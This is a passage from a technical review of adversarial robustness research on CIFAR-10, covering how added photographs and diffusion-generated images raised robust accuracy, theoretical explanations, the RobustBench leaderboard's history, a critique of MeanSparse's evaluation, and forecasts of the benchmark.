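Carmon and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with fewer added images. With 100,000, they got about half the gain they had gotten with 500,000. With 40,000, the result was worse than the baseline, probably because the training settings didn't suit so small a set. They thought the benefit would level off at around 500,000 images for their network and amount of computing. The limit on computing may partly explain this, since each added image came up only about ten times during training, compared with a hundred times for each original one.

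The relevance of the added images mattered less than the Gaussian model suggests. Robust accuracy still improved noticeably when half of them were random, and when about 80% were relevant, the gain was almost as large as when all of them were.

Labels mattered even less. With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and all the other images unlabeled, robust accuracy was about equal to or slightly better than that of the best network trained on all 50,000 labels. With 2,000 labels it was only two points lower. But the network that selected the Tiny Images had been trained on all 50,000 labels, so the experiment used more label information than 8,000 labels contain. Carmon and colleagues acknowledged this and argued that a slightly worse filter would have changed little, which their results with random pictures make plausible.

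Ordinary data augmentation was no substitute for new images. Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, and AutoAugment applies combinations of distortions that an automatic search has found useful. Both improve clean accuracy in ordinary training. In adversarial training, Cutout raised robust accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2% and AutoAugment left it nearly unchanged at 47.4%, but early stopping without either did better.

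These experiments are the clearest success of the 2018 forecast. Its proponents had said that CIFAR-10 was too small, and adding 500,000 images raised robust accuracy by seven points. The result shows that more data helps, but not that the images were necessary, since a better method might have achieved the same gain without them. Earlier that year, the TRADES network had improved on Mądry and colleagues' network by more than seven points with no new images. Even with the added images, the self-trained network's robust accuracy was about 60%, which was 30 points below its clean accuracy.

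Further progress with this approach would also have required a new source of images. CIFAR-10 was unusual because its pictures came from a much larger collection, and even in that collection, Carmon and colleagues could not find many more than 500,000 relevant images without lowering their quality. Later researchers turned to generative models, which can produce as many images as computing power allows.

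## Why do images from a generative model help if they contain no new real data?

A generative model learns from a set of images to produce new ones that resemble them. In 2021, two research groups trained such models on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, generated a million or more new images, and added these to adversarial training. Robust accuracy rose by six to eight points, about as much as Carmon and colleagues had gained from 500,000 real photographs.

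Xing, Song and Cheng note in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that generated images add no information beyond the original labelled data, so it is odd that they help. The generator, the classifier that labels its images and the final robust classifier are parts of one learning procedure whose only input is 50,000 labelled images. The 2018 lower bound covers every such procedure, however many images it generates.

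### Sampling from a fitted Gaussian

In the Gaussian model, the obvious generator really is useless. Take the earlier worked example, with 10,000 coordinates, $\sigma = 6$, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and every entry of $\theta$ equal to 1. A learner with one labelled example uses $z = yx$ as its weights and has a robust error of 72%. Now let it build a generator and train on the output:

1. Fit the generator. The natural guess for the two class centres is $z$ and $-z$, so the generator produces points around these, with noise $\sigma$.
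2. Draw $m$ labelled points and compute their label-weighted mean. It equals $z$ plus new noise, with a standard deviation of $6/\sqrt{m}$ in each coordinate.
3. Let $m$ grow. The new noise disappears and the mean settles on $z$.

After a billion generated points, the learner ends up with the same weights it started with, and its robust error is still 72%. With fewer generated points, the error is higher. Averaging its real example with a single generated one raises the error to about 81%, because the generated example adds noise.

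But if the generator's designer knows that all the entries of $\theta$ are equal, though not their value, the generator has to estimate only one number. It can do this by averaging all 10,000 coordinates of the example, and the estimate is typically off by only 0.06. Points drawn around the estimated centres are almost as good as real data, and a classifier trained on enough of them has practically no robust error. There is still only one real example, and the extra information came from the designer.

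The learner could have used this knowledge of what inputs look like without generating any images. A generator is convenient because adversarial training has no obvious way to use such knowledge directly, but it can use any number of extra images.

### From 50,000 images to a million

Diffusion models have worked best as generators. During training, the program adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in many small steps.

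In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) repeated the robust self-training of Carmon and colleagues, using images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, instead of photographs. They trained the DDPM on the 50,000 training images, without their labels, and generated a million images, 100,000 per class. An ordinary classifier, trained on the same 50,000 images to 95.7% clean accuracy, supplied the pseudo-labels. In the final adversarial training, each batch typically contained 30% original and 70% generated images. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) independently did much the same with ten million DDPM images.

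Two years later, in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. Their version generates images of a chosen class, so each image comes with a label. For their sets of one million, they generated five million images and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results at the 8/255 limit, under AutoAttack or a similar combination of attacks.

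| Work | Weights in the network | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | 36 million | none | 84.3% | 54.4% |
| | 36 million | 1 million | 86.0% | 60.7% |
| | 267 million | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| | 267 million | 1 million | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| | 267 million | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 46 million | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
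| | 46 million | 10 million | 87.0% | 60.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 36 million | 1 million | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| | 267 million | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Wang and colleagues reached 42.67%, eight points above the best earlier result that used no outside images. Their result on CIFAR-10, 70.69%, also beat every entry on RobustBench that had used outside images.

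*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) reported most of the DDPM gains a few months before the paper by Gowal and colleagues. The same team later split that work into two papers, one of which is the Gowal paper, so the two sets of DDPM results count as one piece of evidence.

Generated images can even replace the originals. Gowal and colleagues trained their smaller network on DDPM images alone and got 58.4% robust accuracy, four points more than with the real images. With a still smaller network, Sehwag and colleagues got 53.1% from a million DDPM images and 48.7% from the 50,000 real ones.

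Real photographs still helped more per image than DDPM pictures, though. With the 36-million-weight network, Rebuffi and colleagues reached 63.1% robust accuracy using 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, and 60.7% using one million generated images. This gap would be expected if only the photographs contain new information. In later work, one million EDM images gave about the same accuracy as the 500,000 photographs, although the training settings also differed.

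### How many generated images are enough

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images but kept the network and training length fixed. The table shows robust accuracy at the best point in training and at the end.

| Generated images | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
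| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Most of the gain was reached with 500,000 generated images. But the experiment couldn't properly test the largest sets, because training drew only about 14 million generated images in total (35,000 in each of 400 passes), so most of the 50-million-image set was never used. When Wang and colleagues used 20 million images and extended training from 400 passes to 2,400, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% to 67.3%. They attribute the levelling off partly to the network being too small to use all the images.

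Gowal and colleagues saw a similar gain when they went from one million to 100 million DDPM images and trained five times as long. Their smaller network's robust accuracy rose from 60.7% to 63.4%. Neither comparison separates the effect of more images from that of longer training, though both are probably needed. Without generated images, doubling training from 400 to 800 passes lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%.

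### Which generators work

Researchers usually judge a generator by its Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They run real and generated images through an image-recognition network called Inception and compare the statistics of its internal features. A lower score means the two sets are more alike. Gowal and colleagues tried five generators with the same classifier and chose the best mix of real and generated images for each. They also estimated coverage by taking 10,000 generated images and counting how many test images were the nearest neighbour of at least one of them.

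| Generator | FID | Test images covered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 54.4% |
| A Gaussian fitted to each class | 117.6 | 12% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 26.4 | 34% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 39% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 48% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 49% | 60.7% |

BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM but helped much less. Sehwag and colleagues found the same problem when they trained classifiers only on generated images, using each of seven generators in turn. The generator with the third-best FID came fifth in robust accuracy, at 33.7%, behind two whose FIDs were more than twice as bad.

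FID is more useful for comparing versions of one generator. Wang and colleagues made EDM images with different numbers of noise-removal steps. Five steps gave an FID of 35.5 and a robust accuracy of 57.8%, ten gave 2.5 and 62.8%, and twenty gave 1.8 and 63.4%. More than twenty steps made both slightly worse.

Coverage ranks all five generators correctly, which supports the idea that generated images help by filling in the space around the real ones. Ordinary augmentation does this badly. Rebuffi and colleagues found that 84% of images made with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another, lay closest to a training image and 4% closest to a test image. Photographs from Tiny Images were about equally likely to lie closest to either. But coverage depends on distances between Inception features, which Gowal and colleagues call inaccurate, and five generators is a small sample.

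Coverage may also explain why even the fitted Gaussian helped a little, although its samples are coloured blurs. Gowal and colleagues proved that a network of unlimited size can learn to be as robust as if it had trained on the true distribution, if three conditions hold. The classifier that supplies the labels must be right on all realistic images, the generator must not produce adversarial examples for that classifier, and every region of realistic images must have some chance of being sampled. Most of the generator's output can be unrealistic, because a large enough network can fit those images too.

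A real network has limited capacity to fit generated images. When the images came from the fitted Gaussian, the best training mix contained only 20% generated images, and robust accuracy fell below the baseline when they made up more than 50%.

### A bound on how far robustness transfers

Sehwag and colleagues gave a more exact version of the idea that generated images should lie close to real ones. They define the average robustness $\mathrm{Rob}(h, D)$ of a classifier $h$ as the average distance from an image in the distribution $D$ to the nearest point that $h$ gets wrong. If $\tilde D$ is the generator's distribution and has the same mix of classes, then

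$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)\big| \;\le\; W(D, \tilde D)$$

where $W$ is the conditional Wasserstein distance. To compute it, one pairs real images with generated images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The proof is short. From a real image, an attacker can first move to its generated partner and then on to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. The nearest error is therefore no farther away than those two distances added together. Averaging over all the pairs gives one half of the bound, and swapping the roles of real and generated images gives the other.

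For example, if the nearest error is on average 10/255 away from a generated image and $W$ is 3/255, the nearest error is on average at least 7/255 away from a real one. This average doesn't determine robust accuracy. If every real image had its nearest error exactly 7/255 away, robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit would be zero, but if half had it at distance zero and half at 14/255, the average would be the same and robust accuracy would be 50%.

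The bound guarantees that robustness carries over from a generator close to the true distribution, but not that 50,000 images are enough to train one. So it also doesn't explain why generated images help without new real data.

$W$ is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues used a substitute. They trained a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker altered both, and measured how fast its accuracy fell as the attacks grew. Without attacks, even a four-layer network recognised the output of every generator almost perfectly. With tiny attacks, DDPM images became almost impossible to tell from real ones, while the other generators' images remained recognisable under larger attacks.

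This score ranked all seven generators correctly, but it gives only a lower bound on $W$, so a good score doesn't prove that a generator is close to the true distribution.

### Do the new images just prevent overfitting?

The late fall in robust test accuracy that Rice and colleagues found is usually called robust overfitting, and enough generated images eliminate it. In the quantity experiment, robust accuracy fell by nine points between its best value and the end of training without generated images. It fell by five points with 100,000 generated images and did not fall with 500,000.

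Avoiding the decline can't be the whole explanation, because early stopping does that too. A million generated images raised accuracy at the end of training by 18 points, from 45.3% to 63.5%. Early stopping alone recovers nine of those points. The other nine are a gain over the best accuracy the network reached at any point in training without generated images.

Some of the remaining benefit may come indirectly from stable training. Both groups that worked with the 36-million-weight network tested it with a running average of its recent weights instead of its final weights. Rebuffi and colleagues found that this averaging helps much more when robust accuracy isn't falling. With averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 57.5% without a generator. CutMix added nothing once the network had DDPM images, which suggests that the two help partly in the same way. For the larger network,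 CutMix still added 0.6 points.

Certified training offers a separate test. A network's answer on an image is certified if there is a proof that no allowed change to the image alters that answer. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) added EDM images to the training data for four certified methods. The proof in these methods typically relies on a limit on how fast the network's outputs can change, so if the top class leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the image can overturn it. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each network both classified correctly and certified.

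| Method | Attack limit | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SortNet, no dropout | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.5% | 41.8% | 41.5% | 41.8% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.0% | 37.5% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| LOT, large | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.0% |
| GloroNet, large | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% |

(An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall length of the change instead of its largest entry.)

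Robust overfitting hardly occurs in these methods. The difference between the best and the last training pass was always below half a point, but generated images still helped. They nearly eliminated the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy, which Altstidl and colleagues measured on clean images. The result was the same with one, five or ten million images.

A network's gap without generated images was also a good predictor of how much it would gain from them. With dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, SortNet's gap was 4 points, and generated images raised its certified accuracy by 1.6 points. Without dropout, the gap was 13 points and the gain was 4.3 points.

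The generated images therefore do more than correct one quirk of adversarial training. They make it harder for a network to rely on peculiarities of its training images. Once the gap has closed, they can't help any further in this way. SortNet still certified only 42% of the test images, and more images of the same kind would probably not raise that figure much.

### Are generated images easier, or better labelled?

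Generated images that are easy to classify turn out to be poor training data, which counts against the idea that a generator helps by leaving out odd or ambiguous pictures. Gowal and colleagues trained one network only on BigGAN images. Its robust accuracy was 43.3% on real test images and about 52 points higher on new BigGAN images. For a network trained on DDPM images, the difference was only about six points. They suggest that BigGAN's images are easy because they lack variety. Wang and colleagues found that as they added EDM images, robust accuracy fell on the training data but rose on the test set.

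Better labels help only a little. When Gowal and colleagues replaced their labelling classifier with one that was only 74.5% accurate, robust accuracy dropped from 60.7% to 58.2%, still almost four points higher than without generated images. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on images generated for a chosen class gave 63.4% robust accuracy, compared with 62.5% for images labelled afterwards by a classifier. The labels may not explain even this small difference, since the images generated for a chosen class also had the better FID.

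Xing and colleagues explain why wrong labels matter so little. In simple regression and classification models, they split the extra robust error into a part from wrong pseudo-labels, a part from unrealistic generated inputs, and an interaction between the two. As the attack gets stronger, the part from wrong pseudo-labels shrinks relative to the error of ordinary adversarial training. They also proved that, with no attack, pseudo-labelled data bring no improvement in these models, because the new classifier reproduces the one that supplied the labels.

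### Knowledge built into the generator

None of these explanations shows where the extra information comes from. A generator can usefully fill the space around real images only if it encodes some information about what belongs there, and 50,000 images alone may not determine that. The remaining information could come from the generator's design, as in the Gaussian example, where the designer knew that all the entries of $\theta$ were equal.

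Xing and colleagues proved that this can happen in linear regression. The best ordinary weights $\theta_0$ depend only on how the output varies with the input. The best weights against an attack of limited ℓ2 length also depend on how the inputs themselves vary:

$$\theta_\varepsilon = \big(I + \lambda_\varepsilon \Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}\theta_0$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is a positive number that depends on the attack. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and $\lambda_\varepsilon = 1$, a coordinate with variance 4 keeps 80% of its ordinary weight, while one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. Training a robust classifier therefore requires an estimate of $\Sigma$, and errors in that estimate make the classifier less robust.

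When there are many coordinates, the training examples give a poor estimate of $\Sigma$. But if coordinates far apart in the list are nearly uncorrelated, a generator built on this assumption can estimate $\Sigma$ much better from the same examples. Pictures are similar, in that distant pixels tend to be less alike than neighbouring ones. Xing and colleagues showed that, with enough generated inputs, the error from such a generator becomes negligible next to the error from the labels. Plain adversarial training has no simple way to use the assumption.

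For photographs, the evidence is indirect. The fitted Gaussian, which has almost no assumptions about images built in, added 0.9 points, while DDPM, whose design suits images, added 6.3. Researchers had also compared successive generators by their FID on CIFAR-10 itself, so the choice of design may reflect some knowledge of this dataset.

Wang and colleagues found that a generator helped much less when it was trained without outside images. They tested this on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of the much larger ImageNet. Images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while images from one trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. The second EDM was trained on many more real photographs, so its gain isn't an example of generated images helping without new real data.

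### Choosing and guiding the images

Some generated images may be more useful than others, but selecting them has so far brought only small gains. Sehwag and colleagues kept the DDPM images that scored as most realistic on their test for telling real from generated images under attack, and gained about half a point over choosing images at random.

Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, instead steered the generator by pushing the images in a batch apart from one another during generation. Their theory uses the Gaussian model, with generated clusters centred on $c\,\theta$ and $-c\,\theta$. The number of generated points that guarantees robustness is proportional to $1/c$, so fewer points suffice when the generator exaggerates the difference between the classes. But a generator can only do this exactly if it knows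 the direction of $\theta$, which the learner is trying to find. On CIFAR-10, with a million images, guidance raised robust accuracy from 59.0% to 59.7% with DDPM and by 0.1 points with a faster version of DDPM.

Another option is to change how much generated images count in training. Xing and colleagues adjust this weight automatically early in training. They tested the method on telling aeroplanes from cars, using 1,000 labelled images and 18,000 others, half of which showed neither. Robust accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.7%, about the same as with the best fixed weight. Xing has since extended the theory of training with generated data to two-layer neural networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression*.

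### What this means for the forecast

The 50,000 CIFAR-10 images held much more usable information about robustness than the methods of 2018 extracted. Mądry and colleagues reached 47% robust accuracy with those methods, and a later method reached 70.7% from the same images. The 500,000 photographs used in 2019 were also not necessary for the accuracy they produced. Carmon and colleagues' network reached 59.5% under AutoAttack with those photographs, while a network of the same depth and width reached 60.7% with a million DDPM images instead.

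This counts against the forecast's practical suggestion that CIFAR-10 might be too small. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because Schmidt and colleagues had named prior knowledge as a way around the bound, and a generator designed for images seems to supply it. They had built such knowledge into the classifier itself with their MNIST filters. Here it went into the training data, so the classifier could remain a standard network.

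Prior knowledge may not explain the whole gain. The lower bound may never have applied to CIFAR-10 at this level of accuracy. In that case, adversarial training was using its 50,000 images inefficiently, and the generator helped it use them better. The three-point gain from CutMix gives this explanation some support, because CutMix adds hardly any knowledge about photographs beyond the fact that part of an object is often enough to identify it. Under either explanation, reaching 70.7% robust accuracy didn't require more real data, though this was still 22.6 points below the network's clean accuracy.

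## How much of the leaderboard's rise came from data?

The best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose from 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 73.7% in 2024, a gain of almost 30 points. Added images account for roughly 13 to 15 of those points, better training methods for about 13, and larger networks for most of the rest. The split is rough because the gains from images and methods partly overlap, and the overlap tends to be counted toward whichever came first.

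### The record since 2017

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that holds the current record. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) and *Robust Principles* (Peng and colleagues, 2023) reported two earlier records.

The table shows how the record at the 8/255 limit changed over time, based on an April 2026 copy of RobustBench. The last column gives the best result by the same date for networks trained only on the 50,000 original images. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design.

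| By the end of | Record holder | Network (millions of weights) | Added images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best with no added images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 (46) | none | 87.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 (36) | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% | 53.1% |
| 2020 | Gowal, Qin and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 (267) | photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% | 57.1% |
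| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 (267) | 500,000 photographs | 92.2% | 66.6% | 57.7% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 71.1% | 58.0% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 (366) | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% | 58.1% |

No newer model had overtaken the 2024 record by April 2026. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that this leaderboard still had 98 robust models in July 2026, none newer than 2024. Apparently nobody had added an entry for about two years. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may just have stopped submitting models.

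Without added images, the record rose by 13 points up to 2020 and by only one point after that, while with them it rose by another eight points after 2020. RobustBench's "extra data" column doesn't show this difference because it counts only outside images. It lists the 2024 network, which used 300 million generated images, as using no extra data.

The 58.1% in the last column probably understates what is possible with the original images alone. Rebuffi and colleagues reached 57.5% using CutMix and a network with 36 million weights, and a larger network would probably have done better. Researchers also had less reason to compete without generated images once these were available. Still, results outside the leaderboard are similar. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) introduces a new loss that beat the 2020 result of Gowal, Qin and colleagues by a little over 0.8 points with the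 same WideResNet-70-16 and no added images, so its accuracy is about 58%.

### Why 75.28% is not the record

The robust accuracies in the table come from RobustBench's "best known" column, which lists the lowest accuracy recorded for each model under any attack, including attacks designed for that model. Another column gives the accuracy under AutoAttack alone. The top score there is 75.28%, for a network modified with a technique called MeanSparse.

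Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, start from a network that has already had adversarial training and leave its weights unchanged. Before each activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers), they insert an operation that erases small variations in the network's internal features:

$$a \;\mapsto\; \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

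Here $a$ is the value of a feature, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel over the training images. The number $\alpha$ is the same throughout the network. If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, every value between 1.8 and 2.2 becomes 2. The idea is that values near the mean are too common to carry much information about the class, but an attacker can exploit small changes to them.

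MeanSparse computes the means in one pass through the training images, which took under two minutes. On Peng and colleagues' network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The 75.28% result came from applying MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

The weakness is that the operation is flat around the mean, so a small change to $a$ there doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues noticed that this would interfere with training, which is one reason they add the operation after training. It also interferes with an attacker who follows gradients, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had a remedy, known as BPDA. The attacker runs the real network forwards but replaces the flat operation with a smooth one when computing the gradient.

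With BPDA, the two PGD attacks in AutoAttack lower the MeanSparse networks' scores from 75.28% to 73.10% and from 72.08% to 68.94%. Both are below the unmodified networks' scores of 73.71% and 71.07%. So there is no good evidence that MeanSparse made either network more robust, and it may have made the second one less robust.

Another high entry, which adds a neural differential equation to one of Rebuffi and colleagues' networks, lost points the same way as MeanSparse. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when the evaluation included adversarial images made for the original network. Scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks change much less. For those compared below, the two columns differ by at most 0.13 points.

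### Separating images from methods and size

Gowal, Qin and colleagues ran the cleanest test of added data on the leaderboard by training the same WideResNet-70-16 with and without outside photographs. Adding the photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points, from 57.14% to 65.87%, and clean accuracy by 5.8 points, from 85.3% to 91.1%.

Most of their study examined factors other than data, including losses and network sizes. Their final recipe combined larger networks, a running average of the weights, and a smooth activation function. The usual activation function, ReLU, has a sharp corner at zero. According to Amini and colleagues, earlier researchers had argued that this corner makes it harder to find strong adversarial examples during training, so the network trains on weaker ones.

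Comparing models trained with added photographs separates the effect of the recipe from that of network size. Carmon and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 scored 59.5%. With the 2020 recipe, a network of the same size scored 62.8% and the larger WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.9%. The recipe and the extra size were therefore worth about three points each. Size seems to matter about as much without added images, since the same change of network raised the score by 2.7 points in Gowal and colleagues' 2021 experiments.

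Later changes to the loss and the architecture raised scores much less. A network trained with the new loss described in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) scored 67.7%, compared with 67.3% for Wang and colleagues' network of the same size. Both used 20 million generated images. Peng and colleagues redesigned the WideResNet-70-16 and gained 0.4 points over Wang and colleagues with the same number of generated images.

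The earlier improvements in training were far larger. Among WideResNet-34-10 networks trained without added images, Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.0%, and the best on the leaderboard, from *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), scores 58.0%. Better training alone raised the score by 14 points, about as much as the added images did.

One way to divide up the whole rise is to follow a chain of models from the first record to the last, with as little as possible changing at each step. The chain includes a model from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), in which Wu, Xia and Wang trained networks against small harmful changes to their weights as well as to the images.

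| Step | Robust accuracy | Gain in points | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 44.0% | | |
| Wu, Xia and Wang, same network | 56.2% | 12.1 | method |
| Gowal, Qin and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.1% | 1.0 | size and method |
| The same with photographs | 65.9% | 8.7 | images |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, same network | 66.6% | 0.7 | method |
| Wang and colleagues, 50 million generated images | 70.7% | 4.1 | images |
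| Peng and colleagues, redesigned network | 71.1% | 0.4 | architecture |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, larger network, 300 million images | 73.7% | 2.6 | images and size |

The two steps where images were the main cause add up to 12.9 points. The last step mixes several changes, but model size probably explains only a small part of it. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-82-8, which has about 79 million weights. It scored 71.6% with 300 million generated images, so going from 79 to 366 million weights added only 2.1 points. The last step's increase, from 267 to 366 million, would then have added perhaps half a point. If we attribute the step's other two points to images, images account for about 15 of the 30 points. That overstates their share, because longer training and better generators also contributed to those two points.

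### Images and methods overlap

A different chain would give a different split. Four leaderboard entries from 2019 and 2020 show how much the order matters. All four used the TRADES loss, with networks of similar size:

| | Original images only | With added photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.1% | 59.5% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 56.2% | 60.0% |

The method of Wu, Xia and Wang gained 3.1 points without added photographs but only 0.5 with them. Together, the method and the photographs gained seven points, of which the photographs account for 6.5 if they are added first and 3.9 if they are added second.

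The method probably helps less when there is extra data because the method and the data both reduce overfitting, and a network trained with 500,000 extra images already overfits much less. The comparison isn't perfect, because the networks trained with photographs were slightly smaller and the original TRADES network was built for a limit of 7.9/255 instead of 8/255. These differences are probably too small to explain why the method's benefit shrank so much.

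The chain above puts weight perturbation before the images, so it gives images less credit than the opposite order would.

### What ten times as many images are worth

The gain in robust accuracy from a tenfold increase in training images depends heavily on the starting number. Each estimate below is the gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the training set, which includes the 50,000 original images as well as the added ones.

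| Comparison | Training images | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, photographs | 50,000 to 550,000 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed training length | 50,000 to 1.05 million | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021), 36 million weights | 50,000 to 1.05 million | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| Gowal and colleagues (2021), 36 million weights | 1.05 million to 100 million | 2.7 | 1.4 |
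| Gowal and colleagues (2021), 267 million weights | 1.05 million to 100 million | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed training length | 1.05 million to 50 million | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The first tenfold increase in data added between five and eight points, and each tenfold increase after the first million added about one. The scores in the first row come from an easier attack than those in the other rows, but this should affect the gain less than the scores.

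The later estimates are the least certain, because Gowal and colleagues also trained longer when they used 100 million images, and Wang and colleagues' networks were never trained on most of the largest set. For a network trained long enough to use the images, the true effect of a tenfold increase may well lie outside the range from 0.7 to 1.4.

The quality of the images can matter more than their number. With networks of the same size, Wang and colleagues got nearly four points more robust accuracy from 20 million EDM images than Gowal and colleagues got from 100 million DDPM images. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), recent formulas for predicting robust accuracy include a measure of data quality because poor images limit the benefit of adding more.

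This also makes the leaderboard a poor basis for estimating a trend. The 2024 record used six times as many generated images as the 2023 record and scored 2.6 points higher, which works out to 3.4 points per tenfold increase in images. That rate doesn't isolate the effect of more images, because the network also grew and the image count doesn't measure image quality.

### Forecasts of the score

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks, including robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Participants on the platform Hypermind predicted the best published result as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

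The forecasters expected the record for robust accuracy to rise about four points, to 70.4%, by June 2022. The record was still 66.6%, which Rebuffi and colleagues had set in March 2021, before the contest opened. It passed 70.4% only in 2023, when Wang and colleagues used better generated images.

Of the four benchmarks, only robustness fell short of its forecast. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecasters predicted 12.7% and the best model scored 50.3%. The robustness miss was less serious, since the result was within the forecasters' 90% interval for that benchmark, while the MATH result was far outside its interval. The forecasters also had weak incentives, since each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool covered four years and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each yearly question.

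Steinhardt's next review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), scored only MATH and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so robust accuracy got no official score that year. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s* (2024) compared the contest's forecasts for 2024 with the results to date and found that the forecasts had somewhat overestimated progress on robustness. By then Bartoldson and colleagues had published their 73.7% result.

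The record may be hard to forecast because it rises in jumps. It rose by more than 20 points between 2017 and 2020, when researchers were improving their training methods and had just begun to add photographs. It then stayed within a point of 66% until better diffusion models arrived. In August 2021, a forecaster extending the earlier trend would have predicted too high a record for 2022. Extending the flat stretch from there would have missed the jump in 2023.

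*When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, concerns a harder goal: robustness to attackers who aren't limited to small changes in pixel values. In December 2024, the median of 77 forecasters was August 2026, and the middle half of their distribution ran from July 2024 to July 2029. A quarter of the probability was therefore on dates already past, so many of the forecasts were presumably out of date. The median is weak evidence about unrestricted attacks and isn't evidence about the 8/255 score.

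### The clean accuracy still lost

Robust accuracy doesn't measure how much less accurate a robust network is than an ordinary one on unaltered images. Papers usually report a robust network's accuracy on both attacked and unaltered images, but seldom include an ordinary network's accuracy for comparison. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 robust models, including the 98 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255.

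Those 98 models average 87.5% clean accuracy, 12.0 points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. Part of this gap comes from architecture, because the best ordinary models don't use the WideResNets common in robustness research. The robust models average 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. For the 41 models whose architecture Bunzel could match exactly, the gap is 7.9 points.

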